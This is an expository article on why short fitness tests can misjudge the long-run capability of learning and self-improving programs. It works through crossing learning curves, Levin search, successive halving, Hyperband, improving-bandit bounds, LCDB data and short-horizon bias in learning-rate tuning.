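# Measuring general intelligence with short fitness tests: why early performance may not predict long-run capability

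## What is a short fitness test, and what does it miss?

A fitness test scores candidate programs, and a search uses the scores to select which ones to keep and develop. The term comes from evolutionary computation, in which a computer looks for good solutions to a problem by copying the better ones with small changes and discarding the worse ones. If the candidates are finished solutions, such as factory schedules, one measurement can be enough, because a finished schedule does not improve over time. Programs that learn start badly and get better, so a test that ends early can miss later improvement.

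Anyone searching for a generally intelligent program has a strong reason to keep each test short, because there are many candidates and computing time costs money. But the program that performs best early on may not perform best in the long run.

### Learners, environments and curves

A learner is a program whose behaviour changes with experience. It acts on an environment, such as a maze, a game, a body of software or a stream of numbers to predict. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes this interaction in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with learning from reward. The learner sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that records how well the learner is doing. This cycle repeats, and each action can depend on the whole history so far.

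For a single environment, Legg and Hutter measure performance by the expected total of all rewards, r1 + r2 + r3 and so on, with no last term. Their measure of universal intelligence combines these totals over every environment that a computer could simulate. A real test has a trial length, which is the number of steps, hours or units of computation the learner gets before it is scored. If the trial length is T steps, the test adds up only the first T rewards.

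A performance curve plots a learner's score against time, experience or computation. Machine learning has two narrower terms. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) uses "learning curve" for performance on unseen data and "training curve" for performance during training, plotted against the number of training steps. The difference matters because a program can keep improving on the material it practises while making no progress on anything else.

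A test can report the learner's whole performance curve instead of a single score. Legg and Hutter describe one such test, due to Smith, in which an algorithm poses a series of problems and the result is the learner's cumulative score as a function of time. But a search has to rank its candidates, and when two curves cross, the ranking depends on when they are compared. In practice, the budget determines the time of comparison.

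### Seed AI and the price of a test

The problem is most serious in the search for a seed AI, a program meant to write better versions of itself. In a mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry describes a first version with minimal intelligence that reaches human level or beyond over many rounds of rewriting. This improvement is meant to come from feedback. Yudkowsky (2002) argued in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that even a primitive general intelligence is a tool for building further complexity.

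*12:50, press Return* (2007), a post on the blog Seed AI, describes a small working attempt at this search, programmed in an evening with a friend named Nils. Their "IQ function" scored a program by how well it could generate other programs when it received feedback on how close each attempt came to a target. The best scorer so far became the Challenger and could write new program-writers. If one of those set a new record, the Challenger became the Master and the new program became the Challenger. The search began from a random generator, and by Nils's estimate the first Master appeared after about 15 seconds. The post ends with a wish for a better IQ test and much more hardware.

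Short tests are appealing because a search has to run so many of them. Testing 100,000 candidates one at a time takes just under 28 hours if each test lasts a second, and about 274 years if each lasts a day. A thousand machines working in parallel would cut the 274 years to 100 days at best. Generations still have to run one after another, because the scores of one determine the parents of the next. A search through 200 generations of 500 candidates, with a day for every test, therefore lasts at least 200 days however many machines it has.

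Present-day searches handle far fewer candidates, but each one costs much more to test. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one coding agent (a language model with tools for editing software) and had agents rewrite their own code for 80 rounds, with one new agent per round. Running the full benchmarks on every agent was too expensive, so each new agent first got 10 tasks, and only the promising ones got more. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an agent must solve 4 of 10 preliminary tasks to get a full evaluation. In the median run of HyperAgents, one of the systems the paper compares, 2 of the 40 generations (5%) passed, and the other 38 were tested on only those 10 tasks.

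On 7 September 2007, the Seed AI blogger wrote that a good fitness test was the hardest part of the problem. Because the test must run fast, it checks whether a program can make progress quickly. It covers only the very beginning of a performance curve that has to stay good for many thousands of times longer. For example, a one-second test covers only 0.01% of a run that lasts 10,000 seconds, which is under three hours.

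The blogger compared the quantity worth measuring to "Big O" performance, which describes how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows as its input becomes very large. An algorithm that needs n² steps is faster than one that needs 100n steps on inputs shorter than 100 items, but slower on longer ones. Someone who timed both only on short inputs would choose the wrong one for large jobs, however carefully they did it.

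Evolution has no foresight, as Yudkowsky stressed in 2002, and it builds a complex function only if the parts it needs were already useful for some other reason. A search that ranks new programs on their first second of running has the same limit. It will probably drop a routine for organising memory that helps only after an hour, because in the first second the routine just uses up time.

The blogger's second worry was specialisation. A fast test can include only a few cases, and a program can score well by fitting just those. In the extreme case, a table of ten stored answers gets full marks on a test of ten number sequences. Legg and Hutter similarly object to giving machines human IQ tests because a set of special-purpose algorithms, one for each standard type of question, might earn a respectable score but be nearly useless for anything else.

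Repeating the test makes this worse. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeated optimisation against a fixed set of tasks may encourage adaptation to that benchmark. Repeated selection also favours lucky scores. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a search that scores a starting program and 99 proposed replacements, none of them actually better, and accepts each replacement that beats the highest score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, the search accepts about four "improvements" on average. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the apparent gain averages 2.5 times the typical size of an error, even though the true gain is zero.

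Specialisation and shortness need different fixes. Running the ten-sequence test for a year would still give the table of ten answers full marks, and a test with a thousand varied cases still favours fast starters if each case lasts only a second.

### Two learners

Suppose learner A scores 60(1 - e^(-t/10)) after t steps, and learner B scores 90(1 - e^(-t/100)). Both scores rise steeply at first and then flatten out, with A approaching a limit of 60 points and B a limit of 90. B takes ten times as long as A to cover the same fraction of the distance to its limit.

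This shape arises if the environment presents one of K equally likely situations at each step and the learner masters each situation the first time it comes up. If L is the share of situations mastered so far, the next one is new with probability 1 - L, and mastering it adds 1/K to the share. The expected gain per step is therefore (1 - L)/K, which shrinks as the learner masters more situations, and the expected value of L after t steps is very nearly 1 - e^(-t/K). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives this exponential curve with rate 1/K and notes that it was derived independently in a dozen twentieth-century models, some by way of chemical kinetics or radioactive decay. On this reading, A divides its world into 10 kinds of situation and B into 100. B takes longer to learn because it makes finer distinctions, but those distinctions eventually raise its performance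 to one and a half times A's.

| Steps (t) | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 37.9 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 59.6 | 35.4 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 56.9 |
| 110 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 200 | 60.0 | 77.8 |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 90.0 |

A test that stops at t = 10 gives A about 38 points and B about 9, so a search that keeps the better half of its candidates would discard B. At t = 100 A is still ahead, by 60 to 57. The curves cross near t = 110, and B leads from then on. If the test adds up the scores at every moment instead of using the latest score, B has to make up a large early deficit and doesn't catch up until about t = 257.

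The size of an early score is also weak evidence of the ceiling. Near the start, each curve is almost a straight line whose slope is the ceiling divided by the time constant, which gives 6 points per step for A and 0.9 for B. Another learner, C, with a ceiling of 9 and a time constant of 10, also has a slope of 0.9. After one step, B and C differ by 0.04 points, which any noise in the scoring would hide, but their final scores differ by 81 points.

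Early performance can be even less informative with other learning curves. If the chance of mastering a new situation grows with the share already mastered, as it might when each lesson depends on earlier ones, the curve is S-shaped and the learner seems to learn nothing for a long time.

The numbers for A and B are invented and show only that such a reversal can happen. Reversals do happen with real learners. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, found that very early crossings probably cause learners that would have ended best to be eliminated too soon. A is still the right choice for anyone who needs a program for only 50 steps, but it is a mistake to use the ranking at t = 10 to choose a program that will run for 1,000.

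### Three meanings of "long-run"

A and B keep the same learning rules throughout a run. For programs like these, long-run capability means the height the curve reaches after enough experience. The table shows this learning within a single run.

A self-modifying learner can also rewrite its own code, including the part that learns or makes the changes. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* notes that traditional learning algorithms are hardwired, and it sets out a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Long-run capability here means what the program can do after changing itself, and its performance curve so far may be a poor guide to that. Suppose there are two copies of learner A, and one of them replaces its learning rule with B's at t = 200. A test that runs to t = 150 is long enough to measure the plateau at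 60 for both copies, but it can't show that one of them will later climb to 90.

In the third meaning, a candidate's long-run capability is the quality of the programs it writes and of the programs that they write in turn. In the blog's search, a candidate matters mostly for these successors, and the candidate itself need never improve. (The distinction between a changed program and a successor depends partly on how versions are recorded. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent edits a copy of its own code, and the old version stays in the archive.) The blogger used this meaning in proposing to judge a fitness test by whether its high scorers go on to produce still higher scorers.

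A program's score on its own work may not predict how good its successors will be. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a better result on coding benchmarks indicates better coding ability, and therefore a better ability to self-modify. This is a natural assumption, since editing one's own code is a coding task, but later evidence does not support it. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark performance and its potential for self-improvement. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) examined edits in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine and did not find that better agents made better edits. The estimated relation was slightly negative, with an interval that just included zero.

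Self-editing did produce working agents more often. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, against 33% when the original agent made every edit. So "good successors" can mean at least two things, successors that score higher and successors that run at all. How well a selection signal predicts improvement also depends on the kind of task. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), the original signal picked out the agents that would improve further less often than the 25% expected from random choice on general tasks, but more than 55% of the time on coding tasks.

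A test can therefore fail to measure long-run capability in one sense but not in the others. The trial that ends at t = 10 mismeasures learning within a run, and would do so even if neither learner changed its own code or wrote a successor. The trial that ends at t = 150 measures A's learning correctly but misses the rewrite. A full benchmark can measure an agent's current performance exactly and still lead us to choose a parent whose successors perform poorly. The blog's quick IQ function scored program writing directly but didn't measure how a generator would perform after an hour's practice.

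Researchers often have evidence for one of these but make claims about another. Chen and colleagues read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and separated claims about the final product from claims about the procedure that improved it. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier procedure with a later one from the same starting point and with the same budget.

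## Can a short trial ever be enough to pick the better learner?

A short trial can be enough, but only if the tester can assume something about how the performance curves continue. For any learner P and any trial length T, it is easy to write a second learner, Q, that runs P's code for T steps and then does something else, such as following a far better strategy or repeating one useless action forever. P and Q take the same actions and collect the same rewards during the trial, so no score computed from it can tell them apart.

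Suppose P levels off at 60 points, Q copies P during the trial but later climbs to 100, and a third learner levels off at 80. Any ranking based only on the trial has to rank P and Q the same way against the third learner, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Testing in more environments doesn't help, because Q copies P in all of them. A longer trial would distinguish this Q from P, but another learner could copy P until a step after the longer trial ends.

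Q isn't much more complicated than P either. Besides P's code and the code for what comes next, it needs a counter and the number T, which takes roughly log2 T bits, or 10 bits for a trial of 1,000 steps and 20 for a trial of 1,000,000. A tester might still penalize Q's length by halving a program's prior probability for every extra bit. A switch at exactly step 1,000,000 is then very unlikely, but Q could switch at any later step, so the tester has to add up the probabilities of all those steps. With a standard binary code for whole numbers, the total falls roughly as 1/log2 T, so lengthening the trial from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 only halves it.

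Reading the source code would reveal Q's switch, but no general method can predict every learner's long-run score from its code. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no procedure can correctly decide which programs have it. "Ends up above 80 points" is a property of this kind. For example, a learner could act like A from the previous section while simulating an unrelated program in the background, and adopt B's learning rule if that program ever halts. Predicting the learner's final score would require predicting whether the other program halts, which no general procedure can do.

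Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs. The ceilings of A and B follow directly from their formulas, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine relies on proofs about its own code. A cautious checker could also reject every learner whose future performance it can't establish, though in a search through unfamiliar programs that might be nearly all of them. The theorem also doesn't rule out determining a learner's score at a finite horizon. Running the learner for 1,000,000 steps reveals its score at step 1,000,000, but short tests are meant to avoid such long runs.

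### Scoring only the limit

Early performance can mislead, but ignoring it and ranking programs by their eventual performance is also flawed. The Seed AI blogger's comparison with "Big O" performance points toward such a ranking. Some algorithms that are close to the best possible by this standard show the problem with it.

Levin search works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two numbers that multiply to a given product. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of l bits a 2^(-l) share of the computing time, and checks every output until one is correct. Hutter (2002) states in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that if some program of l bits solves the problem, Levin search takes at most 2^l times as long as that program, counting the time to check its answer. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem,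 so in Big O terms Levin search is as fast as the best program. But for a program of 100 bits the factor is about 10^30. If that program finds and checks its answer in a microsecond, the bound for Levin search is about 40 million billion years.

Hutter constructed an algorithm that replaces the huge factor with 5. It starts from a formal specification of the problem, or from any slow program that solves it, and searches through proofs instead of programs. This is possible because a computer can list all the proofs in a formal system one after another, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) points out. The algorithm divides its time among three processes:

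- The first process gets 10% of the time and goes through the proofs. It looks for any that establish that some program p always gives the right answer and finishes within a time bound t_p.
- Another 10% goes to computing these time bounds for the problem at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it finishes.

For a problem x, Hutter's algorithm takes at most 5·t_p(x) + d_p·time(t_p(x)) + c_p, where the middle term covers computing the time bound, and d_p and c_p are constants that don't depend on x. For instance, nobody knew whether two n × n matrices could be multiplied in about n² log n steps. If a program that provably does this exists, Hutter's algorithm needs at most five times as long, plus lower-order terms, even though nobody has found it.

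The problem is the size of the constant c_p, which Hutter estimates at 40·2^(L+1) times a factor that grows with L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, gives more than 10^302 steps. He calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous" and offers the result partly as a warning about O() notation, in which 10^42 and 1 are equivalent. Despite these numbers, he had some hope for practical use, because other researchers had used Levin search successfully with some care. But he says that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and most of what we would want from a general intelligence has no formal specification.

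A fitness test that scored only performance in the limit would have the same defect. A learner that does nothing for 10^302 steps and then copies B would get the same score as B, and a higher score than A. The test would also be impossible to run, since no finite trial can distinguish that learner from one that does nothing forever.

So a tester has to choose a horizon, N, the number of steps the winner is meant to run. The tester then has to work out how long before step N a trial can safely end.

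### When the order is safe

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied this problem for hyperparameters, the settings of a learning program that a person fixes before training. They treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each candidate setting is an arm of a slot machine and pulling an arm trains that candidate a little more. They assume only that each candidate's learning curve eventually approaches a limit, though it can be bumpy on the way.

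Suppose the tester knows an envelope for the curves, meaning a function g(t) that never increases, shrinks to zero, and bounds the distance between every learner's score at time t and its limit. The better learner's score is then at least its limit minus g(t), and the worse learner's score is at most its limit plus g(t). Once 2g(t) is smaller than the gap between the two limits, the better learner is ahead and stays ahead.

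Learners A and B have limits of 60 and 90, and at time t each one's performance is within g(t) = 90e^(-t/100) of its limit. The limits are 30 apart, so the ranking at time t matches the ranking of the limits once 2g(t) = 180e^(-t/100) falls below 30. This happens at about t = 179.

This calculation uses the limits, which a tester normally doesn't know. But each limit lies within g(t) of the current score, so the current leader is certain to finish ahead once its lead exceeds 2g(t). For A and B, this happens at about t = 220, when B leads by 80.0 to 60.0 and 2g(t) has fallen to 19.9. B overtook A near t = 110, so the tester needs the second half of the trial to confirm that B will finish ahead.

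Learners take longer to rank reliably when their limits are closer together. If B's limit were 66 instead of 90, even someone who knew both limits could not count on the scores being in the right order until about t = 340. If the envelope shrank ten times more slowly, all of these waits would be ten times as long. The same reasoning works for a finite horizon, with the score at step N in place of the limit.

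Every curve that has a limit also has an envelope, but the envelope may shrink arbitrarily slowly without anyone noticing. Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude that without a known rate, a tester can never confirm or rule out that a given candidate is the best. This is the same problem as with P and Q. In simple cases, a tester can derive the rate mathematically. For instance, when a standard training method fits a linear model by least squares, the envelope shrinks roughly as 1/t with high probability. But Jamieson and Talwalkar say that tight envelopes are very difficult to construct outside very simple problems.

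### Successive halving and Hyperband

In practice, people who tune learning programs stop most trials early without knowing any envelope. One common method is successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar adopted from earlier work on random rewards. It starts with n learners and splits a fixed budget equally over log2 n rounds (rounded up). Each round runs all remaining learners for the same number of steps, compares their latest scores and drops the worse half. Since each round has half as many learners as the one before, each survivor gets twice as many additional steps as it did in the previous round.

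Suppose the starting group is one copy of B and seven copies of A, and the budget is 240 steps, split into three rounds of 80. In the first round, each learner gets 10 steps. The copies of A then score 37.9 and B scores 8.6, so the algorithm drops B and three of the A's. The remaining four get 20 more steps each, and the last two get 40 more each. The winner is a copy of A that will never exceed 60 points.

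To survive the first cut, B needs about 110 steps in the first round, which takes a total budget of 8 × 110 × 3 = 2,640 steps. Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that successive halving always picks the best of n learners if the budget exceeds 2·log2 n times the largest value of i(1 + t_i). Here i is a learner's rank, counting from the best, and t_i is the time at which the envelope has shrunk to half the gap between learner i and the best one. For every copy of A, t_i is 180, so the budget is 2 × 3 × 8 × 181 = 8,688 steps, over three times what B needs. Someone who doesn't know the envelope can't calculate either budget.

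They also prove a fallback guarantee for smaller budgets. The winner's limit falls short of the best one by at most 2·log2 n times the value of the envelope at the end of the first round. With 240 steps, this allows a shortfall of up to 489 points. The actual shortfall was 30, and picking any learner in the group would have given a shortfall of at most 90, so the guarantee rules nothing out here.

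In this example, running all eight learners for 110 steps and taking the leader would have used fewer steps, 880 in total. Successive halving saves time when most candidates are bad enough to be removed in the first rounds. Jamieson and Talwalkar find that, if the limits are evenly spread, the budgets that successive halving and equal shares need for n candidates are roughly in the ratio 4n·log2 n to n². With 1,000 candidates, that is about 40,000 to 1,000,000. They also tuned a classifier with 100 candidate settings, repeating the experiment 64 times, and successive halving reached the same low error more than ten times faster than equal shares.

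Successive halving leaves open how many learners to start with. A large group is more likely to contain an excellent learner, but each member gets less time before the first cut. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, proposed to try several compromises in turn. Hyperband runs successive halving in a series of "brackets", each with newly drawn candidates. In their example no candidate runs for more than 81 units of training, and each cut keeps the best third:

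| Bracket | Candidates at the start | Units before the first cut | Candidates that run for all 81 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | no cut | 5 |

The last bracket runs every candidate to the end, which protects slow starters only if the end is late enough. If one unit is one step, all the trials end by step 81, before B passes A, so Hyperband will rank A above B in every bracket. Li and colleagues let the user set the maximum, and note that a larger one gives a better chance of telling candidates apart. They also offer a version that keeps doubling the budget.

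Suppose instead that one unit is ten steps. The first cuts now come after 10, 30, 90 and 270 steps. In a population of mostly A's, a B survives only in brackets 1 and 0, which hold 11 of the 128 candidates. If one candidate in a hundred is a B, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 128 is a B, but only about a 10% chance that one is in either of those brackets. Hyperband reduces the risk of losing a slow starter, but it will usually still lose a rare one.

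How much this matters depends on the candidates. When Li and colleagues tuned neural networks on three sets of images, running the most aggressive bracket repeatedly clearly beat every other method on two sets and nearly tied for first on the third. Early scores in those searches must have predicted later ones well. On a set of handwritten digits, a somewhat less aggressive bracket did best. These experiments compared different settings of one type of network. A search for general intelligence would compare programs that may have little in common, so there is less reason to expect their learning curves to have similar shapes.

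### Curves that only rise and flatten

A tester who can't construct an envelope might still know something about the general shape of the curves, such as that scores never fall and each step adds no more than the step before. This assumption is called diminishing returns, or concavity, and A and B both satisfy it.

The assumption gives a lower and an upper bound on each learner's score at the horizon. The lower bound is its current score. The upper bound is the score it would reach if it kept improving at its latest rate, since later gains can't be larger. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) uses this upper bound to decide which learner to run next, but it can also show when a trial may stop.

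Suppose the horizon is 50 steps, and after 12 steps A has 41.9 points. B has 10.2 and gained 0.80 in its last step, so by step 50 it can reach at most 10.2 + 38 × 0.80, or about 40.7. In this case the tester can stop after 12 steps and choose A without needing an envelope.

With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the same line gives B a ceiling of about 800 points after 12 steps, so the tester can't rule out either learner yet. The tester has to wait until t = 111, shortly after B takes the lead. At that point B has 60.3 points and A can't exceed 60.1. The wait is about half as long as with the envelope.

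Testers who stop before they are certain also have a guarantee. Li (2026) proves in *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* that a curve of this shape reaches at least t/N of its final score by time t, where N is the horizon. So the learner that leads halfway to the horizon will end with at least half the best final score. At 1% of the horizon, the guarantee is only 1% of the best final score.

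These calculations assume exact scores. If each score has an error of about one point, the latest gain has an error of more than a point, and projecting it over the remaining 889 steps gives an error of over a thousand points. Metelli and colleagues therefore average over a window of recent steps and add a margin for the remaining noise. For A and B at t = 111, with a window of 50 steps and their confidence parameter set to 0.01, the margin is about 18 points, which is too large for a tester to distinguish a floor of 60.3 from a ceiling of 60.1.

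Whether a short trial can be enough depends on diminishing returns. Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, describe a learner that scores 0 for the first half of the available time and 1 afterwards, among others that score 0 throughout. All of these curves are nondecreasing, but nobody can tell which learner is good until it is too late. Metelli and colleagues formalize this problem in terms of regret, the difference between the total reward of the best choice and the total a strategy collects. They prove that without diminishing returns, there are pairs of rising curves on which every strategy's regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

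When learners improve with diminishing returns, the method's regret has two parts. The part due to noise grows only as T^(2/3) for a run of length T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so this loss per step shrinks as the run gets longer. The other part depends on how quickly the learning curves flatten. In a test with two learners, where the better one shows its quality only after a fixed share of the run, the method did no better than rival methods for about the first 20,000 rounds but beat them all over the longer run.

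Even so, diminishing returns don't make the choice easy when testing and the final run share the same time budget. Blum and Ravichandran give an example with two learners that improve at the same constant rate until halfway, when one of them stops improving. A tester who has been running the one that stops finds out just after halfway. By then, staying with that learner is better, because the other would have to start from zero and would collect less in the time left.

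Picking the best learner gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Suppose 100 learners all improve at the same rate for the first tenth of the horizon, then 99 stop improving at 0.1 and the last one continues to 1. If the total budget equals one full run, a tester can take at most 10 learners past the point where they diverge, so the chance of finding the exceptional one is about 10%. In general, Blum and Ravichandran prove that with k learners, no strategy can guarantee an expected reward above 3/√k of the best learner's reward. For the 100,000 candidates of the previous section, that is less than 1%.

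Their own strategy comes within a constant factor of this limit if it has a rough value m for the best learner's final score. It runs a randomly chosen learner until that learner's score drops below the line m·t/T, where T is now the whole budget, and then moves on to another at random. The best learner always stays above the line, so the strategy never abandons it. The random order matters because deterministic strategies can lose a factor of k instead of √k, according to *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026).

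The rule never leaves B, but it is slow to leave A. With m = 90 and T = 1,000, the line passes A's plateau of 60 only at about t = 667. For curves known to rise faster at the start, Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, raise this line by replacing t/T with (t/T)^α, where α is below 1. With α = 0.7, the strategy leaves A at about t = 560 and still never leaves B. If every curve is always at least (t/T)^β of its final score, the worst-case loss improves from a factor of order √k to one of order k^(β/(1+β)). For 1,000 learners and β = 1/2, these factors are about 32 and 10, ignoring constants. When the right α is unknown, Blum and colleagues propose learning it from the complete curves of earlier, similar tasks, which requires the tester to assume that the next task resembles the earlier ones.

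Li's strategy doesn't require knowing m. It picks √k of the k learners at random, splits half the budget equally among them, and spends the other half on the leader. Its expected reward is always at least 1/(7√k) of what the best learner would earn. With 100 learners and 1,000 steps, each of the ten trials lasts 50 steps. If the ten include both A and B, A leads by 59.6 to 35.4 at that point, and the strategy commits to A. The guarantee still holds because it requires only about a seventieth of the best learner's total. Such a bound limits how much reward a search can lose, but it doesn't ensure that the search picks the better learner.

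Real learning curves don't always rise and flatten. Metelli and colleagues also tested their method on seven programs that learned to classify film reviews, where single runs may violate either assumption. The method still had lower regret than the alternatives, so it can tolerate some violations.

A self-modifying learner can violate the assumption much more seriously. One copy of A adopts B's learning rule at t = 200. The straight line drawn at t = 150 puts this copy's ceiling at 1,000 steps only 0.002 points above its score at that point, so a tester who trusted the ceiling would wrongly conclude that the learner had finished improving. An envelope for this learner would have to allow a difference of 30 points until it adopts B's rule, so the tester would need to know about the change in advance.

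## How often do early leaders fall behind in machine learning?

How often an early leader falls behind depends on which learners are compared and how early. Some pairs of learners almost never change places, while in others the one that starts behind is likely to end up ahead. The evidence comes from databases of thousands of learning curves and from experiments that continued training long after most testers would have stopped.

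### Learning curves on hundreds of datasets

Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) collected learning curves in *LCDB 1.0* for 20 standard programs that learn to sort examples into categories. They reported using 246 datasets, though a later recount found only 196 because some curves were missing. Trial length here means the amount of training data. They trained a fresh copy of each program on 16 examples, then on about 23, 32, 45 and so on, and measured how often it misclassified examples it hadn't seen. They averaged each measurement over 25 ways of splitting the data, which removes much of the random variation.

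For every pair of programs, they then estimated how often one started worse than the other but did better with all the available data. Gradient boosting and random forests, which combine many decision trees, were likely to finish ahead even when they started behind. The perceptron, a very simple neural network, hardly ever overtook a program that started ahead of it, and other programs often overtook it when it started well. They report a probability for each pair but no overall rate.

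A tester can use these records to correct an early ranking. If a perceptron leads a random forest after 16 examples, that is weak evidence that it will stay ahead, but if the random forest leads, it will very probably stay ahead. A tester searching for new programs can't make this correction, because the candidates have no track record.

Mohr and colleagues concluded that most learning curves are well behaved, meaning that errors keep falling as the data grows, with diminishing returns. Yan, Mohr and Viering called this conclusion premature in *LCDB 1.1*, which covers 32 learners and 265 datasets at four times as many training sizes. The earlier analysis compared only neighbouring sizes, so it could miss a slow rise in error, whereas the new tests compared every pair of sizes. On a curated group of 72 datasets, 14.9% of the curves significantly violated the expected fall in error, the diminishing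 returns or both, compared with 8.1% in the older database.

Some of these curves would mislead a tester more than others. About 6.1% ended with a higher error rate than they had reached earlier, so more data left the learner worse off. Another 5.0% had an error rate that peaked temporarily. And 11.5% violated diminishing returns, so the straight-line ceiling from the previous section could be wrong for them. In the worst case, 5% of curves could be false alarms, but the statistical tests were cautious, and making them somewhat less strict raised the total from about 15% to 19%.

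A few learners account for most of the rule violations. CatBoost, a popular boosting program, broke the rules on 1.5% of the 265 datasets. TabNet, a neural network for tables of data, broke them on 74.3%, mostly because it improved suddenly after a long period of little progress. Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's default settings don't suit small datasets, since it performs well on large ones, but they didn't test whether tuning the settings would remove the problem. With the default settings, a short trial would tend to reject TabNet for jobs it does well.

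One experiment tested how much crossing learning curves affect a search. It used successive halving, which repeatedly drops the learners that are currently worst, on two groups of five learners. In the group whose curves rarely cross, the method almost always picked the best learner or the runner-up. It did so less often in the group whose curves cross a lot, and the learners it picked there had larger final errors relative to the best one available.

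### Predicting the rest of a curve

If the current ranking is unreliable, a tester could instead fit a formula to each curve and compare the predicted endpoints. Mohr and colleagues tried 15 formulas and a baseline that assumes the error rate will stay at its latest value. They ranked all 16 methods by how well they predicted the error at the largest training size. Lower ranks are better, and a method that did as well as the others would have an average rank of 8.5.

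| Share of the data used for fitting | Best formula | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 40% | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 5.2 |

The best formulas have four adjustable numbers. They predict only slightly better than the baseline until the curves are nearly complete, when the baseline does better. These comparisons concern predictions for one learner at a time. For choosing between learners, Yan and colleagues note that fitted formulas often do no better than picking the current leader.

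Learner B from the earlier sections shows why extrapolation is difficult. Suppose the tester knows that B's curve has the form c(1 - e^(-t/k)) and has its scores at steps 5 and 10, which are about 4.39 and 8.56. Exact scores give the correct ceiling of 90. But if the second score is 0.1 points too low, the calculated ceiling is about 61, and if it is 0.1 points too high, the ceiling is about 169. Even when the tester knows the right formula, an error that small can make B's ceiling look almost as low as A's, which is 60.

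### Learning rates that are too small

Short trials can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examines programs that automatically tune a neural network's learning rate, which determines how far the network's parameters move at each training step. A tuning program may have to repeat the training thousands of times, so it usually evaluates each learning rate after a few hundred steps or fewer. Wu and colleagues found that this leads the program to choose a rate far too small for a long run, an effect they named short-horizon bias.

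They explained it with a noisy quadratic, a simplified model small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a learner has two parameters, θ1 and θ2, whose best values are both 0. It tries to minimize its loss, ½(h1·θ1² + h2·θ2²). The curvatures h1 and h2 measure how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Let h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.01, so that the first direction is steep and the second shallow.

The learner never sees the true loss. At each step it sees a version in which the best values have shifted randomly, with a variance of 1. With a learning rate of α, each parameter moves a fraction αh of the way toward its shifted target. If M is the expected value of θ² in one direction, a step changes it to

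(1 - αh)²·M + α²h².

The first term is progress toward 0, and the second is noise from following a moving target. In the steep direction, progress takes only a few steps, after which noise keeps M at about α/(2 - α). A smaller learning rate therefore lowers the loss there almost immediately. In the shallow direction, each step covers only α% of the remaining distance, so getting close to 0 takes hundreds of steps, and a smaller learning rate makes it take even longer.

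Suppose the learner starts at θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 10, so each direction contributes half of a loss of 1:

| Learning rate | Loss after 20 steps | Loss after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The two curves cross after about 46 steps, so any shorter trial favors the wrong learning rate for a run of 200. Using 0.5 for 190 steps and 0.1 for the last 10 works even better and lowers the loss to 0.12. The high rate makes progress in the shallow direction, and the low rate then removes most of the noise in the steep one.

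The bias is strongest when the tuner looks only one step ahead. Setting the derivative of the next step's expected loss to zero gives the best learning rate for that step:

α = (h1²·M1 + h2²·M2) / (h1³·(M1 + 1) + h2³·(M2 + 1)).

Because the curvatures in the numerator are squared, M2 counts for only a ten-thousandth as much as M1. The shallow direction therefore has almost no effect on α, which the rule reduces as soon as the steep direction improves. In this example, α falls from about 0.5 to about 0.02 by step 200. The loss is then about 0.44, worse than with either constant rate, even though each α was the best possible choice for the next step.

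Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 parameters and 250 steps. The one-step rule ended with a loss of 63.86, the best constant setting with 42.19, and a schedule tuned for the whole run with 4.25. They also proved that looking one step ahead is as good as planning the whole run if the loss is measured without noise, or if all directions have the same curvature and noise.

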